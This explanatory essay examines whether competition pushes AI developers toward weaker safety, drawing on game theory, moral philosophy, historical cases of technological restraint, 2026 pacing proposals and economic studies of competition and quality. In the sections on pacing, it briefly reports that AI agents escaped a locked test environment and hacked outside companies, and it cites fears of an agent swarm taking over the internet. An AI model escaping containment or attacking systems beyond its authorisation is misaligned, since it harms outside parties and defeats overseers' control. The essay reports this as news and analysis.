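Hay and Rosamond compared what leaders said in several European countries that faced much the same world economy. In Britain, Tony Blair's government described globalisation as an outside force that the country had to adapt to. French politicians more often called it a threat that Europe could help to resist. Italian leaders usually cited European integration as the outside constraint, above all the conditions for joining the single currency. Leaders in similar circumstances evidently had some freedom to choose what they presented as a constraint.

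They also compared this language with research on how globalised economies were. Paul Hirst and Grahame Thompson, in *Globalization in Question* (1996), had found that trade and investment were concentrated among rich regions and that most multinational companies still depended heavily on their home countries. Dani Rodrik's *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* (1998) reported that countries more exposed to trade tended to have larger governments, perhaps because their citizens wanted more protection from shocks abroad. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that trade forces the state to shrink.

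These findings don't show that governments were unconstrained. Companies that can relocate can win lower taxes even while total public spending stays high, and many countries did cut their corporate tax rates in those decades. Leaders may also describe the same real constraint differently because their voters differ. So the evidence counts against the general claim that there was no alternative, but each tax cut has to be examined separately.

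Hay and Rosamond were not writing about AI, so this reference is extending their method by applying it here. China's rules on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) are a useful test. Abiri reports that the final rules of July 2023 dropped a draft requirement that companies get a licence in advance. This fits the view that competition weakens regulation, but the government kept its security assessments, its register of algorithms and its demand that AI products respect "core socialist values", all of which slow companies down. If rivalry with the United States had forced China to remove whatever slowed its developers, these would have gone too. The government seems to have decided which burdens were worth bearing in a race, including political control. The evidence is indirect, since outsiders can't see how Beijing reached the decision.

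### Who makes the premise true

A speaker may also have helped create the facts the argument relies on. The philosopher G. A. Cohen illustrated this in his 1991 lectures, *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, with a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that the child will not be returned unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay.

Both premises may be true, and the parents may be right to pay. A friend could offer them the same argument as sensible advice. But the kidnapper can't offer it as a justification, because he makes the second premise true and has no defence for doing so. Cohen used this example to develop what he called the interpersonal test. An argument passes the test, and so can fully justify a policy, only if it works when any member of the society presents it to any other. It fails if some people would first have to justify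 their own conduct.

Cohen was criticizing an argument for the British government's 1988 cut in the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of the cut said that talented people would work harder at the lower rate and that the poor would benefit. Cohen asked what happens when a talented rich person makes this argument to a poor one. The premise that the talented will work less at 60% is true because they choose to work less. They would pass the test if they were unable to work as hard at that rate, but if they are only unwilling, they owe the poor person a reason.

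Cohen didn't discuss AI, so the application to AI is again this reference's own. If an AI developer tells a legislature that developers will move abroad unless the country gives them what they need, it is partly announcing what it will do, whereas an economist who said the same would be making a forecast. According to Abiri, Anthropic warned the US government in 2025 that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas" if the government failed to deal with their energy needs. The warning was about electricity, not safety rules, but Cohen's question of whether the company would be unable to stay or would prefer to leave applies to both.

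The comparison with the kidnapper is less exact here, because the competition claim is usually about what rivals will do. A company that says "our rivals will rush, so we must" doesn't control those rivals, though it may influence them. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind. DeepSeek might have built its model anyway. But if the release did help, a company in OpenAI's place could not treat close Chinese competition as something it had no part in creating.

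The companies are also each other's rivals. When the heads of two companies each tell a regulator that the other will rush, each is helping to make the other's premise true. Separately, they can sound like victims. If they together told the regulator that AI companies will cut corners unless the rules are loose, they would sound more like the kidnapper, because they run the companies they are describing.

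A company can answer that it would gladly stop if its rival did, and that stopping alone would only put the more careless company ahead. This answer can pass Cohen's test, which requires only that people justify the conduct that makes the premise true. In the earlier example, the firm that would test if it could trust its rival can give this answer, but the rival can't, because it would skip testing even against the most careful competitor. Cohen's test also doesn't settle what the regulator should do. Just as parents may have good reason to pay a kidnapper, a government may have good reason to loosen a rule for companies that have no right to demand it.

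### If one developer refuses, another will do it

People who work on dangerous technology often say that their part makes no difference. In *"It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It"* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover separated two thoughts that people tend to conflate in this defence: that their contribution is too small to matter, and that somebody else will do the same thing if they refuse.

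Glover argued that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if nobody could detect that share by itself. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who steal lunch from a hundred villagers, each bandit taking one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. Each has plainly harmed someone. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before.

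Glover's example bears on how AI companies count risk, though it is not about AI. If ten companies each release a model that raises the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, each can call its own addition negligible, but together they raise the chance by a full point. The same problem arises with marginal risk, the risk that a product adds beyond what rivals' products already cause. If every company measures only its marginal risk, nobody measures the total risk.

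The argument that somebody else will do it is harder to dismiss. One of Glover's examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because otherwise another scientist would. If the replacement would do exactly the same work at the same time, refusing seems to change nothing about the weapons. Glover looked instead at side effects, including how one person's behaviour encourages others, so a scientist who accepts makes it a little easier for the next one to accept.

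The philosopher Bernard Williams had given the defence its most persuasive form two years earlier, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, George, a chemist who needs work, opposes chemical and biological weapons. If he turns down a job developing them, it will go to a man who will pursue the research with much more zeal. By taking the job, George might slow the work down. Williams used the story to question whether results are all that matters, but a cautious AI company can defend being at the front of the field in the same way. The defence fails if the company does the job as zealously as its replacement would have. Raising large sums, recruiting the best researchers and pushing rivals to match its releases would all be signs of such zeal.

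### Technologies that people held back

Glover's scientist assumes that someone else would do the same work. People who call a whole technology inevitable make the same assumption, and in AI they usually say that China will go ahead whatever the United States does. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that supporters of racing commonly give this as a reason not to try diplomacy. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* objects that popular "common sense" makes AI's present course look inevitable when people could still contest it.

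The claim combines a weak statement, that somebody will build the technology eventually, with a strong one, that restraint now achieves nothing. A developer with good evidence for the weak statement can still be wrong about the strong one, since ten extra years might be enough to learn how to build the technology safely.

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued at length against this kind of fatalism in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She wrote that people concerned about AI had dismissed slowing it down without seriously examining the options. As evidence that nations and scientists sometimes leave valuable things undone, she listed human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos, geoengineering, nuclear power and many kinds of medical research. AI Impacts has since collected such cases under the name "resisted technological temptations". The cases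 vary widely, and each counts against the inevitability claim only if people had strong reasons to go ahead. Biological weapons and early genetic engineering are worth examining closely because both involved real rivals.

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stocks, without any promise that the Soviet Union would do the same. The Soviet government signed a treaty banning the weapons in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992. The prediction that the rival would go ahead anyway was therefore correct. American restraint was still useful, because it made the treaty possible and kept American laboratories from showing other countries how to make the weapons.

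But the incentives to keep biological weapons were much weaker than the incentives to develop AI. The United States could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so it gave up little by abandoning biological ones. Diseases are slow and hard to control on a battlefield, and no company stood to make a fortune from weapons based on them. Grace added that such weapons might not be useful. A government that gave up advanced AI would have no comparable substitute and would also lose civilian benefits. The closest parallel to AI is the American government's worry that its research would give poorer countries a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Anyone who believes that AI techniques spread within months has the same reason to hesitate about AI research.

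In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain genetic engineering experiments that joined genes from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

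Competition was fierce by then, because several teams wanted to be the first to make bacteria produce insulin, which already had a large market. A Harvard team travelled to a military laboratory in England in 1978 because the rules required high-security facilities for work with human genes. The young company Genentech and its partners assembled the insulin gene from chemicals, which the rules treated more leniently, and won the race. A group at the University of California, San Francisco took a shortcut by using a piece of carrier DNA before the authorities had approved it, and had to repeat the work with an approved one.

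This case resembles AI more closely than biological weapons do, because it involved capable teams, a commercial prize and a real advantage in being first. The precautions stayed in place despite this competition, and the authorities later relaxed them largely because the feared accidents had not happened. But much of the research depended on a single public funder that could withdraw its money, there were few laboratories, and one of the safer methods was also the fastest. Also, nobody thought that their country might fall under foreign domination if another team made insulin first.

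Defenders of the inevitability claim can also say that genetic engineering went ahead in the end. That supports the weak version of the claim but not the strong one, since scientists used the delay to work out which experiments needed special care. Neither case, however, combined large private profits with military rivalry, as AI does. The two cases show that rivals can hold back under some pressure, but anyone who cites them as precedents for AI has to explain what would take the place of Nixon's nuclear weapons or the biologists' shared funder.

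## The view that competition binds each actor alone but not the group

A third view combines parts of the other two. A company may well be unable to keep a precaution at an acceptable cost while its rivals drop theirs, but the companies could all agree to keep it, or a government could require them to. A company that says "competition left us no choice" can therefore be describing its own position accurately without fully justifying what it did. To justify it fully, the company also has to show that it tried to get such an agreement or rule.

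In the two-firm prisoner's dilemma, each firm gets 40 when both could have had 50. A manager who claims to be stuck in that game is therefore also saying that a common rule would make the company better off. It is odd to say this and then lobby against every such rule. The manager may have good reasons to oppose a particular rule, but should be able to name a better one.

Many people in AI adopted this view in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman then said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

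### What makes rivals cooperate

Drug companies also gain a lot by being first, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI, think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for much of the harm their failures cause. They argued that these pressures were all weaker for AI companies. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and few rules had been written for AI.

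By cooperation they mean only that each company keeps its spending on safety at an acceptable level. The companies can go on competing over everything else. A company will cooperate if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where p is the chance, in its own estimate, that its rival will cooperate. The letter a stands for what the company gets if both cooperate, b for what it gets by cooperating alone, c for defecting alone and d for both defecting.

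Five changes make this inequality easier to satisfy: more trust (a higher p), a larger shared gain (a higher a), less exposure to a rival's defection (a higher b), less advantage from defecting (a lower c) and a larger shared loss if everybody defects (a lower d). In the two-firm market where a skipped test costs each firm 30, a firm that sees a 50% chance of its rival testing values testing at 25 and skipping at 30, so it skips. Any one of the five changes can make testing the better choice. The figures and examples here are invented.

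| Change | What might bring it about | Testing is worth | Skipping is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 25 | 30 |
| p rises from 50% to 80% | An auditor reports that the rival is probably testing | 40 | 36 |
| a rises from 50 to 62 | Customers buy more once the whole industry tests | 31 | 30 |
| b rises from 0 to 12 | A government promises to buy from a careful firm that finishes second | 31 | 30 |
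| c falls from 40 to 28 | Customers avoid an untested product when they can buy a tested one | 25 | 24 |
| d falls from 20 to 8 | Regulators close the market for a while if nobody tests | 25 | 24 |

When a skipped test costs each firm only 10, trust doesn't help, because a firm gains by skipping even if its rival tests. Less exposure and a larger shared loss won't get both firms to test either, because they only affect what happens when the rival skips. Both firms will keep testing only if the reward for testing together rises or the reward for skipping alone falls. Fines and liability help in both markets. Askell and colleagues point out more generally that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the other way round.

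The conditions also affect each other. If a company has less to gain from defecting, its rival has more reason to trust it and is therefore more likely to cooperate. Distrust can spread in the same way, so they warned in 2019 that needlessly hostile talk about AI development could become self-fulfilling. Like Armstrong and his co-authors, they expected the problem to be worst between companies that are nearly level.

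They leave open whether AI companies would face a collective action problem, and their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also note that a company may underinvest in safety because it fails to foresee the consequences. A deal with rivals won't fix that, because the company already believes it is being careful.

### What the proposals of 2026 would change

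On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for the most capable models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices Wall Street under a government agency's supervision. Developers would share their models with the body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks.

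In the voluntary phase, a developer that holds back a finished model for 30 days risks losing that time to a rival that doesn't take part, so the plan does little to protect developers that wait. If every developer had to wait, none would lose its place by waiting. FINRA can enforce its rules because brokers must be members to deal with the American public, and it can fine or expel them. Askell and colleagues draw a similar lesson from two other industries. People generally regard the American nuclear operators' inspection body as more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. The kind of body Hassabis wants would probably need the same backing, which would be hard to get abroad. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* says it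 is unclear why foreign companies would submit to American approval, and reports that China has called for an organisation open to all countries.

Two weeks later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" for limiting the pace of automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not ask for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary.

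Such tools would mainly affect trust, because a rival has little reason to believe a company's promise to slow its automated research if nobody outside can check whether it has. But the letter itself changed no company's incentives. The AI Daily Brief summarised several criticisms of it, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. People who hold the middle view can answer that no signatory's employer could stop the others, but they then have to explain why the employers didn't make a deal with each other.

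Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing how fast models improve. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research. Under his proposal, companies could keep training models but should take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders should confirm it.

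The essay sets out three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast unchecked AI progress may go.
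3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

Evaluators inside a company would make its promises more believable, which is the kind of help two firms need in an assurance game. They would not stop a company that prefers the shortcut and doesn't mind everyone knowing. The limits in the second step could stop it if they came with penalties. Amodei seems to accept this, since he wrote that the best method was to regulate all American frontier developers, because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others, and Amodei (2026) says in a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that embedded evaluators have started work there.

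On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and put a board committee in charge of these steps. The companies also promise to meet to set common standards, and the accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

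None of these four layers limits how fast anyone may go. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The article adds that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. If each company picks its own auditor and tests, rivals can't easily tell from the results who has been careful, so the accord may build less trust than its list of safeguards suggests. Its one strength is that the signatories promised to set up these controls whether or not the law requires them, and did not make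 the promise conditional on what their rivals do.

### Whether the law lets rivals slow down together

Mike Johnson told reporters that companies don't need the government to tell them to slow down. That is true for a company acting alone, but companies that agree to slow down together may break American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. An agreement to delay new models could fall under that ban because, to customers, it looks much like an agreement to sell less.

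A good motive is a weak defence for an agreement not to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members because, it argued, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The law also has reason to be suspicious of joint restraint, since competitors can agree to take fewer precautions. In 1969 the American government sued the big carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

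Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, treats a coordinated pause as the hardest case of this problem. It quotes one leading AI company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Another Lawfare article sets out proposals for safe harbours, rules that state in advance which kinds of safety cooperation the authorities will leave alone.

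In the two-firm example, legal doubt could turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. When a skipped test costs each firm 30, testing together is worth 50 to each, and skipping alone is worth 40. If the firms need an agreement in order to trust each other, and each expects the agreement to cost it 15 in legal trouble, testing together is worth only 35, which is less than skipping alone. A law meant to protect the public would then have made both firms less careful. An exemption would undo this effect, but it would not stop a firm that wanted to skip the test anyway, because it would permit cooperation without requiring it.

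It is hard to decide how broad the exemption should be. Companies can probably share safety test results without much harm to customers, but an exemption for delaying products could also cover an agreement to hold back a cheaper model that threatens everyone's profits. A legislature could limit that danger by requiring an official to approve each agreement and by setting a time limit on it.

Antitrust law is also a poor excuse for doing nothing. It allows a company to keep a precaution on its own and to publish its own test results. Since a 1961 Supreme Court decision, it has generally allowed competitors to lobby the government together, so AI companies that want a common safety rule can jointly ask for one.

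### The vaccine makers' pledge

Rivals have sometimes publicly promised one another not to cut corners. The heads of nine companies developing Covid-19 vaccines did this on 8 September 2020. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. They mainly promised to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a vaccine had proved safe and effective in Phase 3, the large final stage of testing, in a trial designed to meet the requirements of regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

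Each of them had a strong commercial reason to be early, but much of the pressure was political. President Trump kept suggesting that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November. The head of the FDA had told the Financial Times that he might authorise one before its Phase 3 trial was complete, and Russia had approved a vaccine in August before starting such a trial. Many Americans told pollsters they would not take a vaccine the government had rushed.

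The companies kept their main promise. Pfizer and BioNTech announced their first Phase 3 results on 9 November, after the election, and applied for American authorisation on 20 November. Moderna applied ten days later with Phase 3 results, and Johnson & Johnson did the same in February 2021. Pfizer had originally planned to first check its data after only 32 infections, but it dropped that plan after talks with the FDA, and there had been 94 by the time it looked.

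The pledge's contribution is harder to judge. In October the FDA published guidance asking for a median of two months' safety data after the last dose, so a company that broke the pledge would probably have gained little. But the pledge may also have protected the FDA. Officials can't authorise a vaccine that no company has submitted, and a president who wanted one by election day would have had to find a company willing to break a public promise.

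Other conditions also favoured cooperation. The US government had already ordered doses from most of the nine companies, so a company that came second could still sell its vaccine and had little to lose by cooperating. All of them would have suffered if one rushed product had turned the public against vaccines. Fear of lawsuits explains little, because American law largely shielded the makers from liability. AI companies also share a risk, since a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them. But they lack a regulator with the FDA's power to refuse a product, and nobody has promised to buy from whoever finishes second.

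### When everybody waits for everybody else

If two companies each promise to pause once the other has paused, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down. Such a promise requires nothing of a company until the other pauses, so it is weak evidence that the company wants to be careful. Several AI companies' safety policies contain competitor clauses of this sort.

One way out is for one actor to start with a step small enough to take alone. Askell and colleagues suggest that rivals open up gradually, so that neither has much to gain by cheating at any one stage. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that something like this happened in September, when Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and Altman then announced that OpenAI would do the same. This suggests that at least some conditional promises are sincere. But letting evaluators in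 is the least demanding of Amodei's three steps, and it is little evidence that either company would join the other in a real delay.

Treaty negotiators have another solution, which is to make an agreement binding only once enough parties have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was to take effect only once at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals, had ratified it. A government could therefore sign early without risking being bound alone. AI companies, or a legislature acting for them, could attach the same kind of condition to a limit on the pace of development.

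A company can also make its conditional promise more useful by saying which rivals must slow down, what evidence would satisfy it and how soon it would then act. The phrase "other developers at or near the frontier" leaves all of this open. If it includes every Chinese laboratory, the condition may never be met.

Companies can't do everything themselves, and a government may refuse to help. Alberto reports that Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". A company that sincerely asked for a common rule and didn't get it has a better excuse than one that never asked. It still has to keep the precautions it can sustain alone, and it can keep looking for smaller arrangements that don't need a president's consent.

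### Whether joint rules protect the companies that are ahead

Critics also suspect that the leading companies want joint rules to stay ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new companies couldn't afford the tests and evaluators that rich ones can, and that freely downloadable models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the danger to letting brand-name drug makers write the approval rules for generics. From the other side of politics, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and is preparing to go public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

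Anthropic has replied to this kind of criticism, in a post on X preserved by The Code, that it tries to support rules that slow the leaders and spare their smaller competitors. California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would limit only the very best models and leave alone everyone who is catching up.

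That answers the complaint about small companies fairly well, as long as the exemptions stay in place, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about a cartel. If all the leaders slow down together, each can spend less on its next model while still selling the current one, and customers wait longer for something better. The leaders would profit from this pact even if it made no one safer. The critics therefore have a stronger case against a limit on pace than against shared testing, which barely restricts what companies can sell. They also have a stronger case against limits that companies set and supervise themselves than against limits set by a legislature.

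As smaller companies exempt from a rule catch up, the leaders lose the margin that let them be careful, and more companies end up nearly level. The rule would have to start binding smaller companies before they reach the frontier, so somebody would have to measure how capable their models are.

Chinese commentators make the same accusation about countries. The state newspaper Global Times, as Alberto quotes it, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and to exclude China from governing AI. That leaves out his third step, which is for the United States to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. But Amodei also wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". China has little reason to accept those terms, since it would be agreeing to stay behind.

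## Evidence on whether competition lowers safety

The race models assume that care slows an actor down, so they aren't evidence that it does. The assumption is difficult to test on frontier developers because there are only a few and all of them have rivals. Economists have had more success in other fields, where they can compare similar firms, hospitals or scientists under more and less competition. Their results vary considerably by field, and the differences help predict which AI precautions competition is likely to threaten.

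### Whether care takes time

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. Several teams often work on the same protein without seeing each other's progress, and the team that publishes first gets most of the credit. The database scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so outsiders can measure the quality of the work.

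Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these scores to compare proteins that looked important in advance with proteins that did not. They used facts known before a project began, such as the organism a protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations its structure would receive. Teams were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to race for a protein at the 90th percentile of predicted citations than for one at the 10th. They also finished its structure more than two months sooner, and the structure's quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size moves a structure from the middle to the bottom quarter.

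Difficulty alone does not seem to explain the poor quality of work on important proteins. Allowing for the proteins' complexity barely changed Hill and Stein's result. They also compared other researchers with structural genomics teams, which the US government funds to solve a wide variety of proteins and which care less about being first. Only about 20% of these teams' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everybody else's. If difficulty were the cause, the teams' work on important proteins should have suffered just as much, but it suffered less. In a survey experiment in several fields of science, Hill and Stein also randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who thought they had strong competition worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

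Careful work took time in structural biology, and competition made scientists spend less time on it. But a poor-quality protein structure rarely hurts anyone, and other teams can redo the work. They recovered most of the lost quality by doing so. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming that a typical structure costs $120,000 to replicate. Safety work differs because redoing a rushed test cannot undo an accident that a careful one would have prevented.

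*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), by the same two economists, found that teams that lost a race were less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations. That is a real loss, but the second team still got most of the reward. These scientists were under pressure, but it would be a stretch to say they had no choice.

### Customers who prefer a lenient test

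In other trades, taking a precaution loses a firm customers rather than time. Many governments, for example, rely on private garages to test car exhausts. Drivers want to pass, and a garage that passes them can hope for years of their repair work, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations in New York State, where the government fixes the price of a test. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. On average 93% of cars passed, and each additional station within 0.2 miles raised that rate by about 0.09 percentage points. With one more rival nearby, a station therefore passed roughly one in every hundred cars that it would otherwise have failed.

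The details suggest that the extra passes came from cheating rather than an innocent cause, such as better mechanics in busy areas. There was no such rise at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, which have no customers to lose. The effect also came from cars built before 2001, because the official rules made it easier to hide a fault in those cars by clearing the computer. Newly opened stations, most of which closed within two years, responded at least three times as strongly as established ones.

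The main weakness of the New York study is that nearly all its stations were already in competitive markets. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) examines what happens when a monopoly ends. In Chile, the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area, and about half of the areas have only one. The paper follows the same cars and firms before and after a new rival arrived, using over 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old.

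A rival's entry raised the chance that a car passed the full inspection by nearly 10 percentage points. For the exhaust test alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected about half as many polluting cars. Nearby monitors recorded about 20% more air pollution. The effect was strongest where a firm had previously had no competitors, and further rivals added little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they found almost no effect either. They conclude that the New York figure is small because most of the damage from competition had already happened.

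Their evidence has a weak point too. The government mostly added stations where the number of vehicles was growing, and pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the new stations opened. Barahona and colleagues think the existing stations were building a reputation for easy passes, since they knew about the new rival a year in advance. That is plausible, but some other change in those areas may have raised pass rates.

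The Chilean inspectors illustrate the view that competition constrains each firm alone but not the group. They shared a fixed number of drivers at prices set in advance, so as a group they gained nothing from leniency and risked losing their licences. In the economists' model of two such firms, either both test honestly or both cheat. This is close to an assurance game, yet the firms ended up cheating. They would have been better off if all were honest, but evidently that was not enough to make them trust each other. Barahona and colleagues propose giving each area to a single firm chosen by auction, or assigning drivers to stations and making them pay to switch.

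Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They grade how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the company usually pays for the grade, but investors lose money if it is too generous. Two agencies, Moody's and S&P, long dominated the business. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained customers, the two older agencies' ratings went up, matched investors' view of the risk less closely, and became worse at predicting default.

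However, Fitch did not gain market share at random, and the industries where it did may have differed in other ways. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, allowed for these differences and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Evidence from other countries is more favourable to Becker and Milbourn, but mixed. A study summarised by HKUST (2023), a university in Hong Kong, found that the global agencies rate more strictly when they have more market power. S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose, relative to those in other countries, after American regulators officially recognised a Japanese competitor. But *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share and lower ones after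 DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

Carmakers can also cheat on exhaust tests. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked more cheating to fiercer competition. The researchers measured competition partly by how many similar models a buyer could choose from. As with the inspection stations, most of the pollution affects people other than the buyer.

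### Customers who want to survive

Patients and airline passengers have a much stronger interest in safety than a driver at an exhaust test. In 2006 the National Health Service in England began offering patients who needed planned treatment a choice of hospitals. It paid hospitals a fixed national price for each treatment, so they could no longer attract patients by charging less.

Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, in *Death by Market Power* (2013), compared hospitals with many and few rivals before and after this reform. They found that death rates after heart attacks fell more where hospitals had more competition. A hospital whose market was 10% less concentrated, meaning that patients were spread more evenly over more hospitals, had a death rate about 3% lower. Patients in competitive areas also went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

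Critics object that ambulances usually take heart attack patients to the nearest suitable hospital, so these patients did not choose where they were treated. Gaynor and his co-authors treat these patients' death rate as a sign of how well a whole hospital is run. That is reasonable, but it makes the link between choice and survival indirect. Hospitals with many rivals are also mostly in cities, which differ from the countryside in other ways.

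English hospitals had also competed in the 1990s, with a worse result. Health authorities and family doctors bought care then, and they could bargain over prices. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage, in *Competition and Quality* (2008), found that hospitals with more rivals shortened their waiting times but had higher death rates after heart attacks. Buyers could easily compare waiting times but had little information about deaths.

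Evidence on airlines separates the effect of having rivals from the effect of being short of money. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with higher operating profits tended to have fewer accidents afterwards, and the link was clearest among smaller airlines. Competition usually lowers profits, so this finding gives a reason to expect more accidents after 1978, when Congress let airlines choose their own fares and routes.

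The rate of fatal airline accidents continued to fall in the 1980s, and Rose found no evidence in *Fear of Flying?* (1992) that deregulation had made flying less safe. Her two findings are compatible because Congress had removed the controls on fares and routes but left the Federal Aviation Administration in charge of safety. An airline in financial trouble might skimp on safety within the rules, but it could not legally ignore them to undercut a rival.

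The accident record is limited evidence. Fatal crashes are so rare that a few can change an airline's record, and aircraft were improving throughout the period, so the accident rate might have fallen faster without deregulation. In 1989, Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins found that the new airlines that deregulation let in had a worse safety record than established ones, while Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler found no such difference.

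### Who wants the precaution and who can see it

Set side by side, the studies rule out some simple explanations of when competition does harm.

| Setting | Price | What customers can see | Who bears most of the harm | Under more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car inspections | Fixed or capped by government | Whether the car passed | People who breathe the air | More lenient tests |
| Credit ratings | Set by agencies | The grade | Investors | Probably more generous grades |
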